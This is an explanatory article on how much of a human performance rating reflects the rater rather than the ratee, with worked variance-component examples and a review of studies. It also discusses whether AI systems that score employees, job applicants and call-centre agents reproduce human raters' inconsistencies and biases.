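# AI evaluators of people and the measured unreliability of human raters

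## What a rating contains

A performance rating is a score that a rater gives to another party, the ratee, or to something the ratee has produced. Employers use ratings to set pay and decide promotions, recruiters use them to choose between applicants, and examination boards use them to grade essays. Psychologists have worried about the quality of ratings for more than a century, largely because two raters often give the same person different scores.

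An AI evaluator is any program that scores people or their work. Many of the newer ones run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Vendors often sell AI evaluators as a remedy for inconsistent human judgement. Whether they help depends on what is wrong with the human scores and whether the software has the same faults. Both questions are easier to discuss after breaking a single rating into its parts.

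### What the rater has to go on

In a performance appraisal, a supervisor uses a form to score an employee's work over several months or a year. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, analysed appraisals of 392 managers at a British manufacturer. Supervisors there rated how often they had observed each behaviour, from 1 to 5, on about sixteen items under each of four headings. In a second sample, from banks, retailers and other firms, supervisors rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Gives ongoing and constructive performance-related feedback".

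Supervisors see only part of an employee's work in a year, so they base their ratings on memory, some records and whatever they happened to be present for. Two supervisors of the same employee may see almost none of the same work. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, one knows the employee from dealings with clients and the other from logistics.

An interviewer has far less material, perhaps half an hour, but all of it is first-hand. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers against written descriptions of strong and weak ones. The interviewer also notices tone of voice, pace and facial expression. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues point out in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* that human interviewers take in some of this without meaning to, whereas the builders of an AI evaluator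 choose its inputs explicitly. The evaluator in their study received only the text of the answers.

An essay mark is the rating based on the least information, since the marker has only the text and a scoring guide and often doesn't know who wrote it. On the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, essays receive one score for overall quality on a six-point scale, and according to ETS's *Understand Scores*, a computer program called e-rater also scores them. Some markers give several scores instead. GMAC, the council that runs the GMAT business-school test, commissioned a trial that replaced its single six-point scale with four scales for different features of the writing. Extra scales help only if markers can judge each feature separately, but a general impression of the essay often pulls the scores together, which psychologists call the halo effect.

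Essay markers rate a piece of work, and they all read the same words, so any disagreement comes from the markers. A supervisor rates a person from a year of work that nobody recorded in full, so two supervisors may disagree because one of them was around for the good months. A single piece of work can still misrepresent ability, since an able writer can get an unlucky question. Interviews fall in between, because the answers can be recorded for anyone to check, but the employer wants to know how the applicant will do the job.

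### A rating as a sum

Statisticians write a single score as a sum of parts:

score = overall mean + ratee effect + rater effect + rater-by-ratee effect + chance

The overall mean is the average of all the scores. The ratee effect is how far above or below that average raters in general place this person. The rater effect is leniency or severity, which is how much higher or lower one rater scores everybody than the other raters do. The rater-by-ratee effect is one rater's particular view of one person, after allowing for that rater's leniency or severity and that person's general standing. Chance is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same thing again, such as the effect of a bad mood or a misread line.

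An invented example makes the parts visible. Three raters, Xu, Yates and Zorn, score three employees from 1 to 10.

| | Xu | Yates | Zorn | Ratee's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Cleo | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rater's mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. Ada averages 7, so her ratee effect is +2; Ben's is 0 and Cleo's is −2. Xu also averages 7, which makes Xu lenient by 2 points, while Yates is neutral and Zorn is severe by 2. From these numbers alone Xu should have given Ada 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Xu gave her 10, so 1 point is left over. The same subtraction works in every cell:

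| | Xu (+2) | Yates (0) | Zorn (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (+2) | 5 + 2 + 2 **+ 1** | 5 + 2 + 0 **− 2** | 5 + 2 − 2 **+ 1** |
| Ben (0) | 5 + 0 + 2 **− 1** | 5 + 0 + 0 **+ 2** | 5 + 0 − 2 **− 1** |
| Cleo (−2) | 5 − 2 + 2 **+ 0** | 5 − 2 + 0 **+ 0** | 5 − 2 − 2 **+ 0** |

The leftovers in bold come mostly from Yates, who puts Ben above Ada when both colleagues do the reverse. Yates may hold a settled view of the two, or may have scored Ada on a bad afternoon. We can't tell which from the table, because it has only one score per cell. As the Council of Europe explains in its account of such two-way tables, this lets us estimate only the sum of the rater-by-ratee effect and chance, which statisticians call the residual. Separating them takes a second round of scoring. If Yates gives Ada a 5 again next month and the month after, the −2 looks like a settled view of Ada.

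Real assessments usually need more terms. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* lists seven effects, on top of the overall mean, for one rater's score of one essay on one prompt: the writer, the prompt, the rater, the three pairings of these, and a residual. The pairing of writer and prompt covers the unlucky question, a prompt that is unusually hard for that particular writer.

### Correlation and absolute agreement

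Xu gave the three employees 10, 6 and 5, and Zorn gave them 6, 2 and 1. Each of Zorn's scores is 4 points below Xu's, yet the correlation between the two sets is 1.00. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together around their own averages, so a constant difference in leniency does not affect it. Xu's and Yates's averages are 2 points apart, but their scores correlate at 0.19 because they disagree about which employees are better.

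Absolute agreement is the extent to which raters give the same number, and Xu and Zorn have little of it. If everyone who scores 6 or more gets a bonus, Xu would give one to Ada and Ben, while Zorn would give one only to Ada. The difference doesn't matter if there is a single promotion and one rater scores all three candidates, because either rater would promote Ada.

Leniency can also distort a ranking when different people have different raters. All three raters put Ben above Cleo, but if only Zorn scores Ben and only Xu scores Cleo, Ben gets 2 and Cleo gets 5. Ellington and Wilson (2017) note in *The Performance Appraisal Milieu* that in most cases each supervisor at work evaluates a separate group of employees.

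### Reliability, consistency and validity

Interrater reliability is the correlation between the scores that different raters give to the same people. It treats a difference between people as reliable only if it holds across raters, which *Same as it ever was* describes as the traditional perspective. Because it is a correlation, it does not reflect differences in leniency, so Xu and Zorn have perfect interrater reliability.

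Repeat consistency is how closely a rater's scores agree when that rater scores the same material twice. It can be high while interrater reliability is low. If Xu and Yates both rescored the three employees and gave exactly the same numbers as before, each would be perfectly consistent, but their scores would still correlate at 0.19. The opposite combination is rare, because random variation in a rater's scores lowers agreement with other raters as well as with that rater's own earlier scores.

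Low repeat consistency is easy to test for in software. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and applied to them with identical CVs. The AI scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

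Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it should measure. Two markers who both reward length will agree consistently, but may be measuring little more than how much a candidate can write. Automated interviews can have a milder version of this problem. HireVue, which sells interview-scoring software, calls its models "completely consistent across candidate pools" in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) because the same algorithm scores every answer. Liff and colleagues, four of the five of them at HireVue, compared scores from models of this type with performance measures in five organisational samples and found an average correlation of 0.24. Errors in the performance measures explain some of the shortfall, but perfectly consistent scoring would not have guaranteed a higher correlation.

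Vendors do not always use these words in the same way. HireVue's *The science behind AI scored* uses "reliability" to mean how well a model replicates trained human raters, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the two. This figure does not measure how well the scores predict job performance.

### How researchers estimate the parts

A generalizability study measures how much each part of a rating contributes to the variation in a set of ratings. Several raters score the same people, if possible on several tasks or occasions. An analysis of variance then divides the total variation into variance components, each of which is the share from one source.

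The invented table is small enough to do by hand. Squaring the nine leftovers and adding them gives 12. Only four of the leftovers are free to vary, because every row and column of them must sum to zero, so the residual variance is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. The ratees' means of 7, 5 and 3 have a variance of 4. Each mean averages three scores, though, so a third of the residual variance, 1 point, has leaked into that 4, and the ratee component is 3. The raters' means happen to be 7, 5 and 3 as well, and the rater component is also 3. One third of the variation is about who was rated, one third is leniency, and one third is the residual. (Nine scores would be far too few for a real study.)

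These components give two coefficients, one for each kind of agreement. If only the ranking matters and the same raters score everyone, leniency doesn't count as error, and the dependable share of a single rater's score is 3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.50. If the score itself matters, leniency does count as error, and the share falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 3 + 3) = 0.33. Averaging all three raters divides the rater and residual components by three, raising the coefficients to 0.75 and 0.60 respectively.

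In practice the two can be close. In *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, Brennan works through an example where they are 0.73 and 0.70. The raters were almost equally strict, with a variance component of 0.003 against 0.298 for persons, and the gap came almost entirely from differences in task difficulty. By contrast, in the supervisors' appraisals that Jackson and colleagues analysed, rater-related components made up about half or more of the variation.

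The method depends on overlap between raters. If Zorn scores only Zorn's own team, low scores may mean that Zorn is severe or that the team is weak, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Ellington and Wilson faced this problem with appraisals from a state law enforcement agency. They used outside information, including objective performance outcomes and time in the job, to avoid mistaking differences between the teams for differences between the supervisors. This helps only with the team differences that the outside information captures.

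### AI evaluators

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a score. The prompt contains the material to be rated, an instruction to return a number, and usually a rubric describing what each score means. An employer can use one without first collecting past ratings, and can change the standard by rewriting the prompt. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, study whether language models in this role repeat the known biases of human appraisers.

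The older approach is to train a model on scores that people have already given. HireVue's interview software uses such a model. One program transcribes the applicant's speech, a language model that the company has adapted to interview answers turns the transcript into numbers, and another model converts those numbers into a score for one competency, such as problem solving or adaptability. HireVue (2022) reported training on more than 125,000 ratings by its expert interviewers, covering more than 30,000 answers. Such a model learns to predict the ratings those interviewers would have given, and Liff and colleagues accept that errors in the human ratings will reappear in it. In terms of the sum above, training on many interviewers can average out one interviewer's severity, but the model will learn any preference that they all share.

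Employers already base pay and career decisions on such scores. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres. Supervisors there used to judge an agent by listening to a sample of calls, and software can now analyse all of them for sentiment. This removes the luck of which calls a supervisor picks, but it doesn't correct a fault that affects every call. Many of the union representatives they interviewed suspected such a fault, suggesting that the software may be sensitive to accents. According to the representatives, the resulting metrics can change variable pay by up to 40 per cent.

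At Wonder, an American food company, at least a dozen colleagues score each employee every six months. *'It's very objective'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that an AI system combines their scores and written comments with a measure of how hard the employee would be to replace, then recommends whether to promote them. Managers can override the recommendation. The colleagues' leniency and personal views affect their ratings, and pooling a dozen raters reduces these effects without removing them, so Marc Lore, the chief executive, overstates the case when he calls the result "very objective".

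JPMorgan lets its managers use an internal chatbot to help write their reviews but forbids them to use AI tools to assign performance scores or to decide pay and promotions (Carrier Management, 2025).

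## How much of a human performance rating comes from the rater

Psychologists have measured the rater's share of a performance rating in two ways. Some correlate the scores that two raters give the same employees. These correlations suggest that two supervisors' ratings have between half and two-thirds of their variation in common. Others collect ratings of the same managers from bosses, colleagues and subordinates, then split the variation into components. The best-known study of this kind attributes about 60% of the variation to the individual rater. Both results are sound, but they describe different kinds of score.

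### Correlations between pairs of raters

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance. This was the standard figure for many years, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is based on 40 studies. Peers appeared to agree with each other less than supervisors did.

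If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores of two employees picked at random would differ by 1.1 points on average. Two supervisors whose ratings correlate at 0.52 would still differ by 0.8 points on average when scoring the same employee.

Another meta-analysis, by Conway and Huffcutt (1997), found agreement of 0.50 between supervisors, 0.37 between peers and 0.30 between subordinates. Agreement drops further when the raters hold different positions relative to the employee. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) quotes averages from the same meta-analysis of 0.40 for raters in the same position, such as two peers, and 0.22 for raters in different positions, such as a boss and a peer.

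The newest estimate, from *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou et al., 2024), is higher, with an average of 0.65 over 132 samples. The way the studies were weighted may partly explain this. If nine studies of 100 employees each found 0.70 and one study of 2,000 employees found 0.45, weighting by the number of employees would give an average of 0.53, while counting every study equally would give 0.68. Zhou and colleagues used the Morris estimator, whose weights reflect both how precise each study is and how much the studies' results differ. The more the results differ, the closer the weights come to being equal, so a few huge studies have less influence on the average. This raises the average if the largest studies tended to find low agreement. Some of the rise may also come from the studies included, since there were more than three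 times as many samples as in 1996.

Zhou and colleagues advise against using 0.65, or any other single average, for every job. Supervisors of managers agreed less (0.57) than supervisors of other employees (0.68), so the overall average depends on how many samples of each kind it includes. Conway and Huffcutt had already found a difference between types of job, but later researchers often neglected it.

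The choice of interrater reliability figure matters because researchers use it to correct other results. Disagreement between raters makes a selection test look less accurate than it is, so researchers divide the test's correlation with the ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For example, structured interviews correlate at 0.35 with performance ratings in a meta-analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. Dividing by the square root of 0.65 raises this to 0.43 for all jobs. Using the separate reliabilities gives 0.46 for managers and 0.42 for everyone else. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a reliability for the type of job, or one from the organisation itself.

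Agreement also depends on what the raters have seen. In some research on healthcare and occupational safety, two raters watch the same person at the same time and in the same setting. Burke and colleagues (2014) gave a provisional estimate of about 0.80 for the reliability of such ratings. Two supervisors rating the same employee in an ordinary job have rarely observed so much of the same behavior.

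### Splitting the variation

The correlation between two supervisors' ratings shows how much they disagree, but not what the disagreement consists of. To find that out, researchers need several raters who each score several qualities.

In the larger of the two samples that Hoffman and colleagues analysed, knowing who gave a score helps predict it much more than knowing which quality it was for. The sample covers 22,420 managers who volunteered for a development programme that used a questionnaire called Benchmarks. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. Hoffman and colleagues combined the answers into scores for three broad qualities: leadership, the technical side of management, and dealings with other people. One rater's scores for two different qualities correlated at 0.81 on average. The correlation was only 0.21 when two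 raters scored the same quality, little more than the 0.15 for two raters scoring different qualities.

The idiosyncratic rater effect is the variation shared across one rater's scores but absent from other raters'. Most of these researchers estimated it with confirmatory factor analysis, which treats each score as a sum of unobserved factors, such as one for the manager's general performance, one for each quality and one for each rater. A computer then finds the factor sizes that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

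The study behind the 60% figure is by Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*. They had two samples, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers, who received ratings to help them develop. As in the Benchmarks programme, seven raters scored each manager on three qualities: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager. Scullen and colleagues split the variation into five components:

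- the manager's general performance
- the manager's performance on the particular quality
- the rater's position, meaning a view that bosses, for instance, share with each other but not with other raters
- the individual rater
- chance

Scullen and colleagues found that the individual rater accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one sample and 53% in the other, an average of about 58%. The rated person's general performance and their performance on the particular quality being rated together accounted for 21% and 25%.

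Three later analyses allow a comparison. Hoffman and colleagues used the Benchmarks ratings and an older sample of 2,350 managers. O'Neill, McLarnon and Carswell (2015) studied supervisors' ratings and estimated leniency separately. Jackson and colleagues analysed the supervisors' appraisals described in the previous section. *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2020) had earlier set the components from several studies side by side, including those of Scullen and O'Neill.

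| Share of variation (%) | Scullen, sample with 62% | Scullen, sample with 53% | Hoffman, average of two samples | O'Neill | Jackson, supervisors at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | 13 | 14 | 3.5 | 23 | 29 |
| Particular quality | 8 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rater's position | 9 | 7 | 22 | – | – |
| Individual rater | 62 | 53 | 55 | 50 | 64 |
| Chance and other residual | 11 | 18 | 14.5 | 21 | 6 |

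(The columns do not all add up to 100, probably because of rounding. The last column is for one supervisor's score on one quality.)

The individual rater accounts for at least half of the variation in every column, but the shares of the other components vary widely. General performance, for example, ranges from 3.5% to 29%. One reason is that O'Neill's and Jackson's analyses covered only supervisors. In those analyses, a view that all supervisors share counts as general performance because there are no peers or subordinates to contradict it.

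Scullen and Hoffman both included every position, but they still disagree about the same two rows. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to a statistical shortcut. Scullen and colleagues let the unexplained parts of each rater's scores correlate and measured the rater effect from those correlations, rather than giving each rater a factor. When raters' impressions overlap strongly, this method tends to count the overlap as performance. Hoffman and colleagues gave every rater a factor and linked the factors of raters in the same position. This model fit the data about as well as one that let every pair of rater factors correlate freely, and it needed fewer estimates.

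The dispute barely affects the rater's share. Everything that at least two raters have in common adds up to 31% in Scullen and 32% in Hoffman. They differ over how much of that to call performance and how much to call the shared outlook of bosses, peers or subordinates. These outlooks also overlap. After correction for chance and individual views, the bosses' outlook correlated at 0.86 with the peers' and at 0.55 with the subordinates'.

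Jackson and colleagues point out a weakness in Hoffman's analysis. When a manager had several peers, the analysis used two of them, picked at random and labelled peer 1 and peer 2. A different draw might have given different results.

#### Leniency and particular views

In Scullen's and Hoffman's samples, "boss 1" was a different person for different managers. A boss who gave a manager low scores may have been harsh with everybody or may have thought poorly of that manager in particular. The analysis counts both effects in the individual rater's share.

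O'Neill and colleagues separated supervisors' leniency or severity from the rater-by-ratee effect, which is a supervisor's particular view of one employee. General leniency or severity accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings, and leniency on particular qualities for a further 2%. The rater-by-ratee effect accounted for 25%. Correcting each supervisor's scores for severity could therefore have removed about half of the rater's share in this sample. Jackson and colleagues found that leniency accounted for somewhat less of the variation among the manufacturer's supervisors, at 22%, while particular views accounted for 34%.

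Greguras and Robie (1998), in *A new look at within-source interrater reliability of 360-degree feedback ratings*, could not separate raters' general leniency from their particular views of the 153 managers they rated. Together, these accounted for 28% of the variation in supervisors' ratings, and the residual accounted for 44%. The residual is so large partly because the study analysed answers to single questions, which contain more random error than an average over many questions. Greguras and Robie also found little agreement between raters in the same position, and concluded that organisations need more raters than they use.

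#### One data set, two answers

Jackson and colleagues analysed the same two sets of ratings twice and got very different rater effects. The 2020 paper used all the raters: senior managers, colleagues, subordinates, other contacts and the managers themselves. It attributed only 17% of the variation to individual raters at the manufacturer, and 6% in the second sample, which came from banks, retailers and other firms. The raters' position accounted for 53% and 31%. The later paper analysed only the supervisors' ratings, and the rater-related share rose to 70% and 62%. The 70% is higher than the 64% in the table because Jackson and colleagues count the residual as rater-related. However they averaged the scores, rater-related effects accounted for more than 49% of the variation, general performance for more than 27%, and the particular qualities for between 1% and 11%.

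Jackson and colleagues explain the contrast by the effect of position, which is large in the earlier analysis and absent from the later one. Removing a large component raises the shares of the others but should not change their absolute size. Yet the manufacturer's rater-by-ratee component rose from 0.019 to 0.141. The researchers had also rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the components should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.98 in the later paper but only 0.37 in the 2020 paper. The most likely reason is a correction for the incomplete overlap between raters. The 2020 analysis applied it to every component that involved a rater, and it seems to have shrunk them all. The 17% and 6% are therefore weak evidence against the larger figures. The later paper also analysed colleagues, subordinates and other contacts separately, and found large rater effects in each group.

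### Why 0.52 and 60% can both be right

Each score has a part that is common to both raters and a part that belongs to one rater. If both raters' scores vary equally, the correlation between them equals the fraction of the variation that comes from the common part. (Squaring the correlation, as statistics textbooks often do, instead measures how well one rater's scores predict the other's.) With a correlation of 0.52, 48% of the variation comes from what the two supervisors don't share, including leniency, particular views and chance. With a correlation of 0.65, the figure is 35%.

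In Scullen's samples, the individual rater and chance together accounted for about 70% of the variation in ratings. The remaining 30% is common to raters in the same position, so ratings from two such raters should correlate at about 0.3.

In Hoffman's Benchmarks sample, the components that two bosses share add up to 31% of the variation in bosses' ratings. The actual correlations between two bosses averaged 0.32 (0.36 for the technical side of management, 0.32 for dealings with people and 0.28 for leadership). Correlating pairs and splitting the variation therefore give the same answer for the same ratings, so the gap between 0.52 and 60% must come from differences in the ratings and in how researchers combined them.

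#### Who rates

The 0.52 and 0.65 are for supervisors only, but Scullen's and Hoffman's headline figures average over raters in several positions. Hoffman and colleagues also report each position separately:

| | Individual rater's share (older sample / Benchmarks) | Shared by two raters in that position (older sample / Benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Bosses | 43% / 56% | 42% / 31% |
| Peers | 53% / 64% | 28% / 25% |
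| Subordinates | 52% / 58% | 31% / 33% |
| The managers themselves | 69% / 70% | – |

Supervisors have the smallest individual share in both samples. Self-ratings have the largest, partly because nobody else rates from that position. Including peers, subordinates and self-ratings therefore makes the rater's share look bigger than it is for supervisors, who do most appraisals. Everyone rated in these samples was also a manager, and Zhou and colleagues found that supervisors agree less about managers than about other employees.

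#### What researchers average, and what they count

Every row of the next table uses O'Neill's components to show how much the design alone can change the reliability. Out of a total of 100, general performance accounts for 23, the particular quality for 6, leniency for 25 (including the 2 for particular qualities), raters' particular views of employees for 25 and the residual for 21.

| Score | Shared part ÷ total | Reliability |
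|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, one quality, different supervisors for different employees | 29 ÷ 100 | 0.29 |
| One supervisor, one quality, same supervisors for everyone | 29 ÷ 75 | 0.39 |
| One supervisor, average of many qualities, different supervisors for different employees | 23 ÷ 71 | 0.32 |
| One supervisor, average of many qualities, same supervisors for everyone | 23 ÷ 48 | 0.48 |
| Average of two supervisors and many qualities, same supervisors for everyone | 23 ÷ 35.5 | 0.65 |

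The 25 points of leniency are excluded from the total when the same supervisors score everyone, as with Xu and Zorn in the previous section, but count as disagreement when each employee has different supervisors.

Averaging a supervisor's ratings over many qualities removes most of the residual, along with the differences between qualities. It does not reduce the effects of the supervisor's general leniency or overall view of an employee, because both affect all of that supervisor's scores. Only adding another supervisor reduces those effects. Averaging two supervisors' ratings halves the 25 points for particular views to 12.5.

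The supervisors' judgements are the same in every row, but the reliability ranges from 0.29 to 0.65. (The last row matches Zhou and colleagues' average by coincidence.) A researcher could truthfully report both that half of the variation in these ratings comes from the rater and that the final scores have a reliability of 0.65.

Jackson and colleagues' results for the manufacturer show the same thing. One supervisor's score on one quality had a reliability of 0.30. Averaging over about two supervisors raised it to 0.46, and averaging over all four qualities as well raised it to 0.50. Even with about two supervisors, that is slightly below the classic figure of 0.52 for one.

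#### What the designs leave unexplained

Some of the gap remains after these adjustments. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 0.57 is for supervisors rating managers. Hoffman's samples also had pairs of bosses rating managers, but the two bosses' ratings shared only 31% to 42% of the variation. According to Jackson and colleagues, each employee in the studies behind the older meta-analyses typically had a separate pair of supervisors. That makes O'Neill's 0.32 the fairest comparison with 0.52.

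Supervisors in the pooled studies may have seen more of the same work, which would fit Burke and colleagues' 0.80 for raters who watch together. The purpose of the ratings may also matter, since the managers in Scullen's and Hoffman's studies were all rated for development. Neither explanation has firm support here.

About 35% to 70% of the variation in one supervisor's overall ratings, including chance variation, would not be shared by another supervisor. The low end comes from Zhou and colleagues' average for all jobs, and the high end from development ratings and appraisals of managers. Some of this variation may reflect accurate information that only one supervisor had, so it is not necessarily all error.

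### Overstated retellings

Many people outside psychology know these results from the *Harvard Business Review*. *Reinventing Performance Management* (Buckingham and Goodall, 2015), an article about a new appraisal system at the consulting firm Deloitte, says that Scullen's study covered 4,492 managers and that raters' peculiarities explained 62% of the variation in ratings and actual performance 21%. Those percentages come from only one of the two samples that make up the 4,492. In the other, the rater's share was 53% and the share for performance was 25%. The 21% is also only what raters in different positions agree on, so calling it "actual performance" goes too far. The raters could all be wrong in the same way, or a boss could be right about something the others never saw.

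*Most HR Data Is Bad Data* (Buckingham, 2015) cites three estimates of how much of the variation in performance ratings comes from the rater: 71%, 58% and 55%. It adds that no other factor explained more than 20%. The 58% is Scullen's average and the 55% is Hoffman's. But Hoffman and colleagues attribute 22% to the rater's position, which is above Buckingham's 20% maximum.

The 71% has a bigger problem, because the analysis it comes from, by Mount and colleagues (1998), had no separate component for the rater's position. Any outlook that bosses shared with each other was therefore counted in the individual rater's share. Hoffman and colleagues reanalysed the same 2,350 managers with a component for position, and attributed 49% to the individual rater and 25% to position. These managers are also one of the two samples behind the 55%, so Buckingham's three percentages do not come from three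 independent sets of data.

Academic summaries can also mix up the components. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster et al., 2024) describes Scullen's 21% to 25% as "ratee main effects", meaning how well a person does overall, but that range also includes performance on particular qualities. General performance alone was 13% and 14%.

A rater share of 62% describes how scores vary across thousands of managers, not how much of any one employee's score comes from the boss. If an employee's boss is neither lenient nor severe, and the employee's colleagues all see the same strengths, the score may barely depend on who gave it.

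## Whether differences between raters are error

In 2000 the journal *Personnel Psychology* published a debate over whether researchers are justified in treating the part of one supervisor's ratings that another supervisor would not share as measurement error. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argued that they are not, while Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, argued that they are. Psychologists still have not settled the question, partly because the usual data can't settle it.

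### The case for error

The argument of Schmidt and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. A rating should measure the employee's performance, so it shouldn't matter which qualified supervisor gives it.
2. Two supervisors of one employee are therefore like two versions of the same test.
3. Whatever their ratings have in common reflects the employee.
4. Whatever they don't have in common comes from leniency, halo, random slips in answering, or passing states such as mood and tiredness.
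5. The correlation between the two supervisors is therefore the reliability of a rating, and researchers should use it to correct other results.

They wrote that interrater reliability "is the only appropriate reliability coefficient" for correcting the measured accuracy of a selection test.

The first premise is the strongest. If an employee's bonus depends on which of two managers happened to fill in the form, most people would call the difference an error, whatever caused it. That would be true even if the harsher manager gave the same low score every year.

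The fourth premise is much weaker, because it is a claim about causes, which a correlation cannot establish. It also depends on a broad definition of halo. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* (Lance, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) quotes another paper in which the same three psychologists wrote that the part of an overall impression unique to one rater "is halo error". By that definition, a supervisor who correctly notices something that every colleague has missed is committing halo error.

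Murphy and DeShon disputed the second and fourth premises. They argued that rater effects are systematic, so they cannot be random measurement error. Supervisors may rate the same employee differently because they hold different positions, have different relationships with the employee, or are pursuing different political ends. Schmidt and colleagues answered that this confuses reliability with validity. They added that if any difference between raters might be real, nothing would ever count as error and psychologists could not measure anything, a conclusion they called "nihilistic". Murphy and DeShon replied in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that psychometrics had moved beyond the parallel-test model decades earlier, and that a measurement model should fit what researchers know about how people produce the scores.

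Each side makes a point that the other doesn't fully answer. A boss who rates someone low every year out of dislike is systematic and still wrong. Murphy and DeShon's argument therefore shows that rater differences aren't random, but not that they are accurate. The charge of nihilism still goes too far, because generalizability theory, the method Murphy and DeShon recommended, lets a researcher count part of the rater's share as error and part as real. However, it is hard to find evidence for how to divide the two.

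### Two supervisors who are both right

Adding invented numbers to Jackson and colleagues' example of the client and logistics supervisors shows how much this matters. Dana divides her time equally between clients and logistics. On a scale from 1 to 10, her client work deserves an 8 and her logistics work a 4, so the whole job deserves a 6. The client supervisor gives her an 8, the logistics supervisor gives her a 4, and neither has misjudged the work they saw.

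Each score is still 2 points off as a rating of the whole job, but whether those 2 points are error depends on what the company uses the rating for. If it is setting a bonus for the year's work, the average is right and either supervisor's score alone would be wrong. If it wants someone to lead a client team, the 8 is the right score, and averaging would remove knowledge the company needs.

Suppose hundreds of employees have jobs like Dana's, and the quality of their client work correlates at 0.52 with the quality of their logistics. If each supervisor is perfectly accurate about the half they see, their ratings will also correlate at 0.52, the classic figure for two supervisors. Two other supervisors who see the whole job but misjudge it at random could also give ratings that correlate at 0.52, so nobody could tell from the correlation alone which pair was which.

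They are not equally good, though. When a supervisor judges the whole job with random error, 52% of the variation in the ratings reflects performance on the whole job. When a supervisor judges half of the job accurately, the figure is (1 + 0.52) ÷ 2, or 76%. The difference affects how much researchers correct the correlations for selection tests. Correcting for a reliability of 0.52 raises the correlation for structured interviews from 0.35 to 0.49, while correcting for 0.76 raises it only to 0.40 (assuming the interview predicts both halves of the job equally well).

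The advantage shrinks as the job divides into more parts. With four equal parts, each correlating at 0.52 with the others, a supervisor who sees one part perfectly gets 64%. With very many parts the figure falls to 52%, so seeing one small part perfectly is no better for judging the whole job than seeing all of it imprecisely.

### Bosses, peers and subordinates

Lance and colleagues argue that raters can differ because of real differences in what they observe and value, which is most plausible when the raters have different relationships with the employee. In what they call the normative accuracy model, a rating is a true score plus bias plus chance, and anything peculiar to bosses or to peers counts as bias. They contrast this with an ecological perspective based on James Gibson's work on vision, which treats perception as serving the perceiver's purposes. On this view, people notice what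 matters for their own dealings with someone. A graduate student, for example, may teach an introductory class, work alongside other students and take an advanced seminar. The class, the fellow students and the professor each see different behaviour and want different things from the student, so there is no reason to expect their ratings to agree.

The two views make different predictions. If the outlook that supervisors or peers bring is mere bias, it shouldn't correlate with outside measures related to performance. Lance and colleagues report three tests of this:

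- In 1992 Lance and two co-authors studied 261 US Air Force mechanics, using their own ratings and those of supervisors and peers. They compared each group's outlook with mechanical aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of sixteen correlations were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, where chance alone would produce about one at most.
- A 2006 study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties found much the same.
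- Hoffman and Woehr studied 440 participants in an executive MBA programme. The subordinates' outlook correlated most strongly with measures of leadership skill, and the peers' outlook with measures of interpersonal skill.

The MBA result is the most informative because it suggests that the groups each know something different. All three results are evidence against the view that these outlooks are pure bias, but they don't show how much of an outlook is accurate. A little real information mixed with a lot of prejudice would also produce significant correlations.

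Lance and colleagues also cite a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in which parents and teachers disagreed about children's symptoms, and the disagreement held over three months. The researchers concluded that the children behaved differently at home and at school. That may be right, but a parent with a fixed and mistaken view would produce the same lasting disagreement.

Hoffman and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the variation in ratings to the rater's position. Before that, they recount, an earlier analysis had found that two peers' ratings were no more alike than those of a boss and a peer, and by 2005 Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones considered the effect of position disproved.

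In any case, evidence about differences between positions doesn't apply to disagreements between two supervisors in the same position, which are the main subject of the dispute. Lance and colleagues acknowledge that individual raters differ well beyond what their positions explain. Yet they propose replacing 0.52 with much higher reliabilities, averaging 0.89 in an illustration where each of 520 managers was rated by one supervisor, one peer, one subordinate and themselves. With only one rater in each position, a supervisor's personal leniency and grudges can't be separated from the outlook supervisors share. By counting all of this as reliable, Lance and colleagues make the opposite mistake to counting it all as error.

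### When raters watch the same work

One way to investigate the dispute is to have raters watch the same work. If supervisors disagree mainly because they watch different work, these raters should agree much more than supervisors do.

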